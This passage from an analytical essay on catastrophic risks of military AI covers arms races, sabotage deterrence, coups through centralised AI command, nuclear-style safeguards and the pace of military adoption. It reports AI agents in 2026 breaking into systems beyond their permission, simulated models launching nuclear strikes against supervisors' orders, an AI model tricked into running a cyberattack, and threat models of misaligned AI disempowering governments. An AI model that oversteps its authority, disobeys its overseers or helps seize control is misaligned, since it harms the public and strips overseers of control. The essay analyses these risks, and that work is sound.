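Spending has grown since then. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, still less than 2% of its budget. Compared with Bloomberg's figure, that implies growth of about 18% a year, but the two figures cover different categories, and spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race. The arms race label still doesn't fit,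 though this is hard to say with confidence because China publishes no separate total for military AI.

Scharre nevertheless thinks the competition is dangerous. He calls it a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. During the First World War, for example, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French progress with poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained much.

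He also fears that people who believe a race is under way will cut corners on testing. Developers of the V-22, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. But the programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, so this is better evidence of the danger of haste than of the effect of foreign competition.

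A true arms race could also lead to war because, as Powell explains, a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever. Suppose two equal rivals each receive 50 a year but must spend 15 on weapons, leaving 35. If each has a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of their combined 100, each can expect an average of 40 a year from fighting, provided the winner can then disarm. AI spending is far too small to create this incentive today.

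### Wars with a lower political cost

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons make war easier for leaders to justify at home, because a state that attacks a weaker country with machines faces less domestic opposition. They expect states of similar strength to have more small clashes, any of which could escalate. They also expect the weapons' military value to push states towards an arms race. None of these effects requires AI with superhuman abilities.

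The claim about small clashes fits Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which players responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crew. It also fits the theory of preventive war. If machines reduced the share of value that war destroys from 20% to 10%, the shift in power needed to make war unavoidable would fall from 25 percentage points to about 11.

But fighting with machines protects soldiers more than it protects ports, factories and cities. Leaders would know that a war between great powers would still be ruinous, even if it began with drones. The argument by Simmons-Edler and colleagues is therefore strongest for attacks on weak states. Such attacks could still matter to great powers if rival patrons intervened.

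Their argument is also compatible with Scharre's. He measured what governments were spending, while they describe why governments might want to spend more. The incentive to race could exist even if budgets do not yet reflect it.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Some proposals for preventing a shift in power could themselves start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any superpower will disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a vastly more powerful AI. Knowing this should deter everyone from trying to dominate the others. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

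*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalating series of methods. States could begin by launching cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a rival's models, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or chip factories. The paper cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These precedents are not very reassuring, because neither target had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

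In the bargaining example, successful sabotage would help keep the peace. Delaying the shift by a single year was enough to make a settlement possible. But sabotage is also an attack, and as a threat model it contains its own route to war:

1. One state comes to believe that a rival is close to superintelligence.
2. It tries to sabotage the project, but the attempt fails or the rival discovers it.
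3. It bombs the data centre.
4. The rival retaliates, and neither government can back down without appearing to surrender.

The belief in the first step could be false. A mistaken intelligence report, like the one about the Chinese ship's cargo, might be enough to start the sequence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore says that stability would require each side to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it.

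Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes. A company that protected its models well against theft might therefore force a frightened rival to choose between bombing and doing nothing. Attacking the chip supply would be no safer, since many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

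Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer the worry about escalation by arguing that the alternative to MAIM, a government crash programme to build superintelligence, would typically lead to extreme escalation. They also think threatened states will resort to sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and they treat physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and cyberattacks.

This defence depends on their prediction that states would attack anyway. Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive war over AGI unlikely, and if they are right, threatening AI projects could increase a danger that would otherwise be small. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, rivals would be safer if they agreed beforehand which projects are intolerable. That would be difficult because a company training a commercial chatbot and a government pursuing superintelligence may use the same chips in similar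 buildings.

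## Control of armed forces through a few AI systems

A great power could also suffer a catastrophe without fighting another state, if someone seized control of its own armed forces. This is hard today because armed forces consist of many people, each of whom can hesitate, ask questions or refuse. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that automation could remove this protection.

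### Why armies of people fail in parts

Armed forces turn one broad order into thousands of specific ones. A government decides to take an island, an admiral tells particular ships where to go, and a gunner fires at a bunker. This works because nearly everyone obeys, but people at every level have a little room for judgement. They can point out that an order doesn't fit what they see on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A treacherous or deluded general therefore can't count on everyone to obey.

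Software that carries out every order leaves no room for objection. Torges sees the shift to such software beginning with "loyal wingman" drones, such as the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. One crewed plane directs several of these drones, which replace pilots who might have objected. A larger drone could then receive a general task, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and direct a swarm by itself. If software also replaced the staff at the headquarters above the swarm, and at the one above that, a single person could end up commanding a force with nobody else in it.

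Headquarters have begun to try such software. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which AI drew up plans in less than a minute, and 97% of its solutions were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their solutions were rated viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and experienced planners still had to complete the work. But results like these will tempt armed forces to cut staff officers, who may be the first to notice that an order makes no sense.

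Putting an army under the control of one AI system can make a coup much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plotter needs six of an army's nine brigades, and each commander has a 20% chance of joining, independently of the others. The plot has about a 0.3% chance of success. If one AI system controls all nine brigades and the plotter has a 20% chance of gaining control of it, the plot has a 20% chance. These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the difference because real commanders often wait to see which side is winning, although their waiting also gives the government time to respond.

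### Whether people refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders offers little protection if they obey anyway, and many have. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers, and few of those present tried to stop it. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, did so by landing between the soldiers and a group of villagers. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing's Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, and other units opened fire. In 1991, however, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

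Soldiers' refusal to obey is an unreliable safeguard, but even rare refusals can deter plotters, who don't know beforehand which soldiers will refuse. They have to sound out officers one by one, and any of them might report the plot. With an automated force, plotters could skip this step, which would weaken protection even if most soldiers would have obeyed.

Officers who keep their jobs can also lose their independence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day is only rubber-stamping them. An army could have an officer at every level and still have few people able to stop a bad order.

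### A hack, a coup or a system with its own aims

An enemy who hacked the system controlling an automated military network could turn its weapons on their owners or order them to do nothing. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a cyberattack on roughly thirty organisations, disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model carried out most of the operation. Attackers linked to a state had deceived the model by presenting the attack as an authorised defensive exercise. AI can therefore help hackers, and an AI commander could be deceived in a similar way. However, taking over a military network would be much harder than attacking ordinary organisations, and the intruder would have to keep control long enough to use it.

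An insider, such as a president who had lost an election or a general with the right codes, could stage a coup without hacking the system, by giving orders that it accepted as genuine. The coup itself might kill few people, far short of a million, but it is a risk factor because it could lead to civil war, to mass killing by a ruler who no longer needs soldiers' consent, or to confusion over who controls nuclear weapons. During the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters cut Gorbachev's communications, including his link to the nuclear command system.

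The remaining danger is that the AI itself could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Torges considers both catastrophic mistakes by such systems and deliberate attempts to disempower a government. Mistakes are the more familiar problem. Small Wars Journal points out that when a Patriot missile system misidentified a British jet in 2003, the failure was in a single missile battery, whereas a flaw in a shared AI model would appear everywhere the model was used.

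Evidence for deliberate disobedience comes mainly from simulations. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports a study of twelve models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. The study has the same limits as the other simulated crises, but it casts doubt on the assumption that software would at least obey orders.

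A coup could also make an AI takeover easier. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power, and can't easily use other people to control it.

### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without someone directing each one. In 2026 several agents at AI companies attacked outside computer systems they had no permission to enter. Common Dreams' *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems* mentions that an OpenAI agent attacked an Australian government portal and that swarms of agents tried to gain access to secure areas. These incidents are strong evidence that capable agents can exceed their authority without any person planning it, even at companies with exceptional technical expertise. The swarms are especially relevant because if an army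 used many copies of one model, the copies could misbehave together.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that an army is about to lose control of its weapons. The companies' agents had considerable freedom to act on computers, and some were being tested on their hacking ability. A program that only labels ships on a map has no such freedom. Trying to overthrow a government would also require an agent to pursue a much larger aim, for much longer, than breaking into a website does.

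The major military AI contracts of 2025 and 2026 are secret, according to Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, so outsiders can't tell how closely military agents resemble the ones that misbehaved. The Pentagon has disclosed some uses, including its Agent Network, launched in June 2026. The network continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, according to War on the Rocks. People still select the targets. The company incidents would become more relevant if the Pentagon let such agents act on the options they generate.

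### How much of the force and how many systems

A coup may need only a small part of the army. Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961 with about 3,500 troops from an army of about 600,000, because most of the rest did not resist. A modest number of autonomous weapons near a capital might be enough in similar circumstances.

Holding a country against resistance would take far more than hijacking its drones. Drones need people to refuel, rearm and repair them, and a hijacked fleet would soon be useless if those people walked away. A lasting takeover by a hacker or a misaligned system would therefore require either automated supply and maintenance as well as automated weapons, or many people willing to cooperate. No great power is close to that level of automation, and a US directive quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* still requires weapons to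 allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The number of separate systems matters too. Suppose the nine brigades depend on three AI systems instead of one, with three brigades on each. A plotter who needs six brigades must now take over two systems. If the plotter has an independent 20% chance of taking over each system, the plot's chance of success falls from 20% to about 10%. If the chance for each system is only 1%, the plot's chance of success falls from 1% to about 0.03%. Separation therefore reduces the risk by a much larger factor when each system is already hard to take over. A flaw shared by all three systems would cancel most of the benefit.

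The Pentagon has several AI suppliers. Its GenAI.mil platform offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. But these are largely tools for office work and planning, and the Pentagon reaches them all through the same platform. It also depends increasingly on privately developed software, according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves towards autonomous warfare*. A corrupt employee at a supplier could therefore be as dangerous as a corrupt officer.

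Targeting is more concentrated. War on the Rocks reports Project Maven's claim that it has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. Another War on the Rocks article warns that vendors control the "ontologies" of such platforms, the definitions the software uses to classify what it detects. If someone changed the definition of a hostile ship, the error could reach every headquarters at once. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls the wider problem "algorithmic monoculture". Commanders who all rely on the same models lose the variety of thinking that would help them notice what the models miss.

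Commanders have good reasons to connect their systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* lists a proposal by David Petraeus and Curtis Buzzard for a new American command with broad authority to integrate autonomous weapons. Better integration would help different weapons fight together, but it could also let an intruder move from one to the next.

### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear command

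Nuclear weapons have long given a few people control of overwhelming force, and Torges suggests adapting three kinds of safeguards that nuclear states developed in response.

Integrity of command means that weapons act only on genuine orders. Many American nuclear weapons have locks that require a code, so a thief could not simply set one off. A drone could reject any order without a valid cryptographic signature. But a signature proves only who sent an order, so it would not stop a traitor with the right key, or an attacker who fed an AI commander false information to make it issue the order itself.

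Containment limits how much of the force one compromised person or system can reach. A rogue submarine crew could at worst fire the missiles on its own boat. An army could likewise put its drone fleets on separate networks and use different software for each, so that one flaw wouldn't expose them all. This would cost more and make it harder for the fleets to share information.

Soundness of command is a check on genuine orders from the top. A military can provide it by requiring a second person's consent. In a widely told account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Vasily Arkhipov withheld his consent when the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. A military can also let subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. General John Hyten, then commander of American nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order to launch was illegal.

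Software, like soldiers, might be able to refuse orders. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* treats it as an open question whether an autonomous command system could apply ethical principles reliably under stress or attack, and how anyone would verify this. Engineers could more easily test a narrow rule, such as a ban on firing inside the country without a second authority's approval. But whoever could change the rule would have great power over the force.

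Torges expects leaders to welcome integrity and containment because they protect leaders' control, but often to resist soundness because it constrains them. Nuclear command largely fits this expectation. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine defines nuclear command as the president's exercise of authority, and no other official has a veto. In *REMINDER*, Berlinski cites the nuclear analyst Joe Cirincione's objection that no president should have absolute authority to launch. China's rules also give launch authority to one man.

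The incentives are more mixed for military AI. Leaders may neglect containment if integrated forces fight better, and they may favor a two-person rule that restrains their generals but not themselves. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic also only partly fits Torges's prediction. Savage Minds recounts that Anthropic restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous systems. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose and designated the company a "supply-chain risk". The government was resisting outside limits on its use of AI, but a company that can restrict an army's software is another point of control, and a government could object to that without wanting to do anything illegal.

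Someone other than the commander may therefore have to insist on soundness. In a democracy, the legislature could refuse to fund a largely automated force unless using it inside the country required a second authority's consent. A governing party that expected to lose the next election would have a selfish reason to agree, since its opponents would soon command the same force. An authoritarian ruler who expects to stay in power doesn't have that reason to agree.

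## The argument that militaries are cautious and slow

Nearly every route from military AI to catastrophe requires armed forces to adopt the technology and rely on it for something important. People who have worked inside those forces often doubt that this will happen soon. Their argument combines four claims:

1. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they want to keep control of them.
2. Procurement, testing, poor data and training delay adoption, often by years.
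3. The delay gives people time to find and correct mistakes.
4. Armed forces are most careful where a mistake would do the most harm.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. A navy that spends ten years arguing over the budget for a badly designed system is slow but not careful, while an army can properly test a simple drone in two weeks. Delay is therefore weak evidence of caution, although people often treat the two as the same thing.

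### What armed forces want from a weapon

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz argues that armed forces that want to win have their own reason to reject weapons with serious safety flaws, because such weapons do not work well. One objection is that militaries tolerate computer networks they know hackers can enter. Horowitz replies that such a network works well until somebody attacks it, whereas an algorithm can fail even without an attack if its training data were inadequate or people use it for the wrong task.

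Officers do sometimes refuse AI because they don't trust it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a warship captain who postponed an AI software update during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024. The captain was unsure about using the system in combat. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, blames a lack of doctrine and training, but the captain's doubt was also a safeguard.

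How much reliability people demand depends on what they could lose if the technology fails. A Ukrainian soldier whom Steckler interviewed was far more relaxed about unreliable technology than the captain: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." He could take that view because Ukraine's drones are cheap and plentiful, whereas the captain could have lost a ship and its crew.

Self-interest therefore protects best against failures that harm the military using the weapon. It protects less well when the victims are foreign civilians, and hardly at all when a weapon does exactly what its owner wants but frightens a nuclear-armed rival, because no reliability test would reject that weapon.

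### Eight barriers in the American armed forces

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, fitting new systems into units, and human oversight. His main example is autonomous drones.

One technical problem is that small drones cannot carry much computing power or a large battery. The best object-recognition software that runs on such hardware performs about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. Enemies also try to deceive the software. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Simpler forms of AI already help, and assisted navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But those drones still have human pilots, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

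Money and political support do not quickly remove the other barriers. In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Replicator programme, which promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause of the shortfall. The retired general Jack Shanahan recalled that when he asked a congressional committee to fund a new AI centre, he left feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes".

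But delays vary enormously. The table compares four of Steckler's examples with CJADC2, a programme of software and new procedures that helps command centres combine and act on data. The CJADC2 case comes from *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025), an article by two former Pentagon officials.

| Project | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence | Contract in 1992 | First system in service in 2008 | 16 years |
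| Army fitness test | Development from 2013 | New test in 2025 | 12 years |
| MQ-8C uncrewed helicopter | Contract in 2012 | Clearance for operations in 2019 | 7 years |
| CJADC2 | Widespread criticism of the programme | Worldwide use | About 2 years |
| LUCAS attack drone | Contract in summer 2025 | Combat in the war with Iran | Less than a year |

The Army took longer to change its fitness test than the Pentagon took to deploy new command software worldwide. The LUCAS drone was also developed quickly, because it is cheap and its designers copied an Iranian drone that already worked. The THAAD missile defense system took much longer, partly because its manufacturer, Lockheed, rushed the early work. After years of failed tests, the company told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame.

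Steckler's interviews are informative, but he chose whom to interview, and he interviewed too few people to represent the whole military. He also considers autonomous drones to be among the hardest military AI to adopt. Software that summarises intelligence doesn't need a new battery or a factory, so his evidence probably overstates how long most military AI will take to spread.

### Slowness as protection from enthusiasm

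Morgan Plummer, another former Pentagon official, defends the delay in *The Case for Caution* (2025). He thinks slowness may be all that protects the Pentagon from its own enthusiasm for AI. He wants it to use AI now for logistics, administration and intelligence analysis, but not to redesign the armed forces around it. He thinks no AI system should help to select and attack targets until an independent team has tried to break it.

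His main example is the Pentomic Army of the 1950s. American generals expected tactical nuclear weapons to dominate the next war, so they replaced the Army's traditional regiments with small battle groups that could disperse and survive. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the battle groups were too small for prolonged fighting. The experiment took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the wars it faced. In the early 2000s the Army reorganised again around automated and uncrewed vehicles, and wasted tens of billions of dollars because the technology never matured.

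These are good reasons not to rush, but they undermine the claim that armed forces are cautious by nature. The Army twice reorganised itself before it knew whether the technology would work. The Pentomic case counts especially against the idea that caution grows with the stakes, because it involved nuclear weapons. Sceptics can fairly reply that planning to fight with nuclear weapons is different from letting a machine fire them, but the Army's leaders were still overconfident about the most dangerous weapons they had.

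Militaries outside the United States face obstacles too. Science|Business reports on the findings of *The Very Long Game*, a 2024 book of case studies on defence AI in 25 countries. One of its editors, Heiko Borchert, compares the excitement about the technology to a soufflé, which looks impressive until somebody pokes it. Almost every country wanted AI to assist people rather than replace them. Most concentrated on software that learns from large amounts of data, which armed forces struggle to collect because their enemies do not share theirs.

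Ukraine was the notable exception. It wanted more autonomy because Russian jamming kept cutting the links between drones and their operators. Borchert reports that Ukrainians argue more autonomy is the responsible choice, since nobody knows what a drone will do once it loses its link. The case studies describe late 2023 and early 2024, so they are better evidence of how slowly AI spread before language models became common in military work than of how fast it is spreading now.

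### The American push for speed

On 9 January 2026, eighteen days after Plummer's article appeared, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda that ordered speed rather than patience. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises them for defence contractors. The main memorandum, headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026), sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and requires offices to share their data.

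Defence Industry Europe reports in *U.S. Department of War launches AI Acceleration Strategy to fast-track military adoption* that each project has one accountable leader and an aggressive timetable, and that the strategy is supposed to directly support more than three million personnel. Much of that support consists of chatbots. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. The GenAI.mil platform attracted users quickly, though not all three million personnel necessarily use it.

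Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said in a speech that the department would treat obstacles in testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He created a team that can waive any requirement not set by statute. American law requires realistic field tests of weapons, so the team cannot waive those. But Steckler reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon had already cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%.

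Leaders can also loosen human oversight without new technology. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives commanders wide discretion over how much human judgement is appropriate. The administration ordered an update to the directive by September 2026.

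Orders from the top do not always lead to adoption, though. Steckler cites an Army history, subtitled "An Elusive Goal", of attempts to reform defence purchasing between 1960 and 2009. In August 2025 Plumb and Horowitz complained that the Pentagon was stuck in pilot projects and had just demoted its main AI office. They think slowness hurts the United States, because they expect whichever of the American and Chinese militaries adopts AI more widely to gain the advantage. They also argue that the Pentagon need not choose between speed and safety, because human oversight and clear accountability already guard against catastrophic mistakes.

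### Adoption in war

The war with Iran is better evidence than memoranda that militaries can move quickly. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that analysts used to process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image-recognition software raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000.

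If those figures are right, Maven could process about fifteen times as many targets as American forces struck on an average day. This supports part of the sceptics' case, because AI had removed one bottleneck while aircraft, munitions and human decisions still limited the campaign. Steckler adds that faster targeting neither changed how America fights nor brought strategic success. But Maven's capacity also means that the military had quickly adopted AI for targeting, where a wrong database entry can kill people.

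Ukraine has shortened its testing even more. Approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. Steckler attributes the change partly to Ukraine's fight for survival. War can also loosen ethical limits. Borchert says that "wars readjust your normative preferences", and Science|Business gives the example of facial recognition software that several European countries consider illegal. Ukraine uses it to identify dead Russian soldiers, among other things.

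Russia may have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had directed it towards the station but left the choice of target to its software, according to the New York Times investigation described in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* reports that the drone had no radio transmitter and that its Nvidia computer held unencrypted software, which investigators could reconstruct. Russian developers had trained the software to recognise civilian targets such as fuel tanks. The drone headed for the tanks but hit a nearby building.

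These accounts all depend on the New York Times, so they count as one source. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials and on specialists who examined the wreckage. The missing transmitter shows that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but not that the drone chose its target, because a weapon flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either. The recovered software is stronger evidence. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington still said only that this "would be" the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone.

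*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) has a headline that overstates the drone's independence, because people chose the petrol station. But a weapon that picks its own target within an area chosen by people is still autonomous. If the investigators are right, Russia used an experimental one in a city before it could reliably hit a fuel tank. That would contradict the claim that armed forces insist on reliable weapons, at least when the weapon is cheap and the people at risk are on the other side.

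### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can also restrain military use of AI. Anthropic tried to do this in 2026 by setting limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Steckler reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded, and that both companies faced criticism and resignations.

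In a similar conflict in 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google did not renew its contract, but Maven continued without it and became central to the bombing of Iran. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons. A company's refusal can therefore delay the armed forces only if its product is hard to replace or its competitors refuse too.

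People who rely on military caution cannot count Anthropic's restrictions as part of it, because the Pentagon was willing to punish the company to avoid them. The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon was about to field weapons controlled by Claude. An army has an ordinary reason to reject a supplier's veto, since it might need the software in a crisis the contract did not foresee. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how their armed forces fight.

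### China and Russia

Official Chinese doctrine is as ambitious as Hegseth's strategy. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and its military has been preparing for it since. China also has an advantage in manufacturing. Steckler reports that Chinese companies make more than 80% of the world's commercial drones and 90% of those sold in the United States. The shortage of batteries and motors that would slow an American expansion would be a much smaller problem in China.

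Factories do not solve the other problems, and Borchert says that authoritarian governments face many of the same obstacles as democracies. China can collect vast amounts of data on its own population, but he doubts that software trained on that data would work well against foreigners. China also has not fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have had no chance to learn in combat when such systems fail.

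Chinese experts themselves write about these weaknesses. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found worries about data, communications and whether AI can be trusted. A 2020 paper by his colleague Ryan Fedasiuk, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, found widespread concern about strategic stability and unintended escalation.

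These writings show that Americans are not alone in their caution. They are weaker evidence of what China will do, because the writers do not command forces and have an incentive to stress technical weaknesses when they want research funding. The training of Chinese soldiers may be better evidence. They reportedly practise "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting flaws in its algorithms. An army that trains this way knows that AI can be fooled, though its leaders may believe that only the enemy's systems are vulnerable.

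Russia shows the greatest contrast between official position and practice. Its diplomats say that people should remain in control of autonomous weapons, but they oppose a new treaty to limit them. Its defence ministry has set up a special department for AI. The Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that the use of AI at the front has outpaced diplomacy. It also shows how Russia gets round one of its main obstacles, which is getting hardware. Ruberry writes that Nvidia does not sell the drone's computer in Russia, but that buyers can get it through resale markets.

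Russia and Ukraine have both relaxed their standards under the pressure of war, despite their different political systems. China is at peace and still has time to act on its scholars' doubts. Whether a country is at war may therefore explain its pace of adoption better than whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship.

### Whether delay makes military AI safer

Delay helps with some errors. Suppose a flaw in a targeting system causes a failure once every 10,000 hours of use. A cautious force tries the system on ten vehicles for 100 hours a month each and can expect its first failure after ten months. A hasty force puts it on 1,000 vehicles at once and can expect ten failures in the first month. If engineers need three months to fix the flaw, the hasty force can expect about 30 failures before the fix, and the cautious force about one.

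But long trials catch a flaw only if it appears in peacetime. A flaw that appears only when an enemy jams the sensors may cause no failures in ten months or even ten years of trials. A trial on an American range also does not show how Chinese commanders would interpret the system's behaviour in a crisis.

Somebody must also act on the results of the trials. In 2014 the Army began pairing its Apache helicopters with an old reconnaissance drone, the Shadow. The drone took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could, so some units left theirs behind when they went to war. The Army kept the programme until 2025, and Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the programme. Soldiers had found the mistake years earlier, but they had no good way to report it, and their commanders earned promotions by reporting success.

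Much of the delay also comes from the need for runways, spare parts and trained pilots. A chatbot needs none of these, and a single decision can give it to a million people. The analyst whose chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo did not have to wait for a procurement programme. An agency that approves a chatbot cannot review every question people then ask it. The military's slowest processes therefore protect against autonomous bombers much better than against careless intelligence reports.

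War removes other delays when a mistake could be most dangerous. Steckler expects political and bureaucratic barriers to fall first in a total war with China, followed by cultural resistance. During the Second World War the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was finished, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire. Shortages of components and high labour costs would last longer, and commanders would still demand some minimum of safety and reliability. Steckler thinks these limits would push them towards large numbers of cheap, simple drones, mostly with human pilots, instead of advanced autonomous ones. If he is right, war would speed up the adoption of software more than that of autonomous weapons.

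Militaries can also lose lives by being too cautious. Horowitz writes that leading Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted repeating and breech-loading rifles even though the technology was mature, and that this distrust probably made their army fight worse. In Iraq, hundreds of American soldiers and marines died because mine-resistant vehicles arrived several years late. An AI system that could expose a false warning of nuclear attack would be useless if officers ignored it.

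Horowitz also thinks that slight distrust of a good warning system could be useful, because it would make officers check an alarm. The right amount of distrust depends on whether too much trust or too little would do more harm. An officer may prevent a war by spending two extra minutes checking an alarm, but distrusting a good rifle puts a soldier in more danger.

He thinks the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy AI before anyone has solved its reliability problems. Slow technical progress may be safe because armed forces won't use the systems, and fast progress may be safe because the systems will soon work. So how long adoption takes matters less than whether militaries adopt AI before it is reliable. Cutting the testing office while distributing chatbots makes premature adoption more likely, even if the Pentagon's drone programmes remain years behind schedule.

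### Which dangers remain if adoption is slow

Slow adoption weakens the arguments for catastrophe that depend on large numbers of new machines. A flash war requires fleets that can fire on each other without human approval. A disarming first strike requires sensors that can follow submarines and mobile launchers, and every year of delay gives the other side more time to build decoys. A plotter trying to keep control of a country through one AI system would need to automate supply and maintenance as well as weapons. If Steckler is right about batteries, factories and training, none of these is likely to be possible soon.

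Slow adoption hardly reduces the danger of bad AI advice, because officials already use the software. A more cautious Pentagon could reduce it by checking AI-generated reports better, but a slower drone programme would make no difference. The same is true of errors in target lists, which became more dangerous when Maven let staff process more targets.

A state can also fear a rival's AI more than its capabilities warrant. Chinese planners can read Hegseth's promise of an "AI-first" force, but they probably won't hear that a captain postponed a software update. A state that adopts AI slowly but boasts about its speed may frighten its rivals without becoming much stronger. Those rivals might then disperse their missiles or prepare to launch on warning, which would be dangerous even if the American programme were years behind.

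Caution offers the most protection against letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders want to keep that decision, and American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of nuclear command. But Horowitz expects this caution to depend on having a secure arsenal, which would make it least reliable in states that fear losing their weapons in a first strike. The slow pace of American military procurement is therefore little reassurance if the danger comes from North Korea.

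The risk of preventive war depends on how quickly rivals adopt military technology relative to each other. If the United States and China both take fifteen years to adopt a powerful technology, neither has much reason to fear a sudden shift in power. If one takes five years and the other fifteen, the slower state faces a decade of growing disadvantage. This is why Steckler and Plumb and Horowitz want the United States to move faster. Chinese officials can make the same argument about China, and each side's fear of falling behind makes it harder for either to stay cautious.

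## What treating military AI as a catastrophic risk would change

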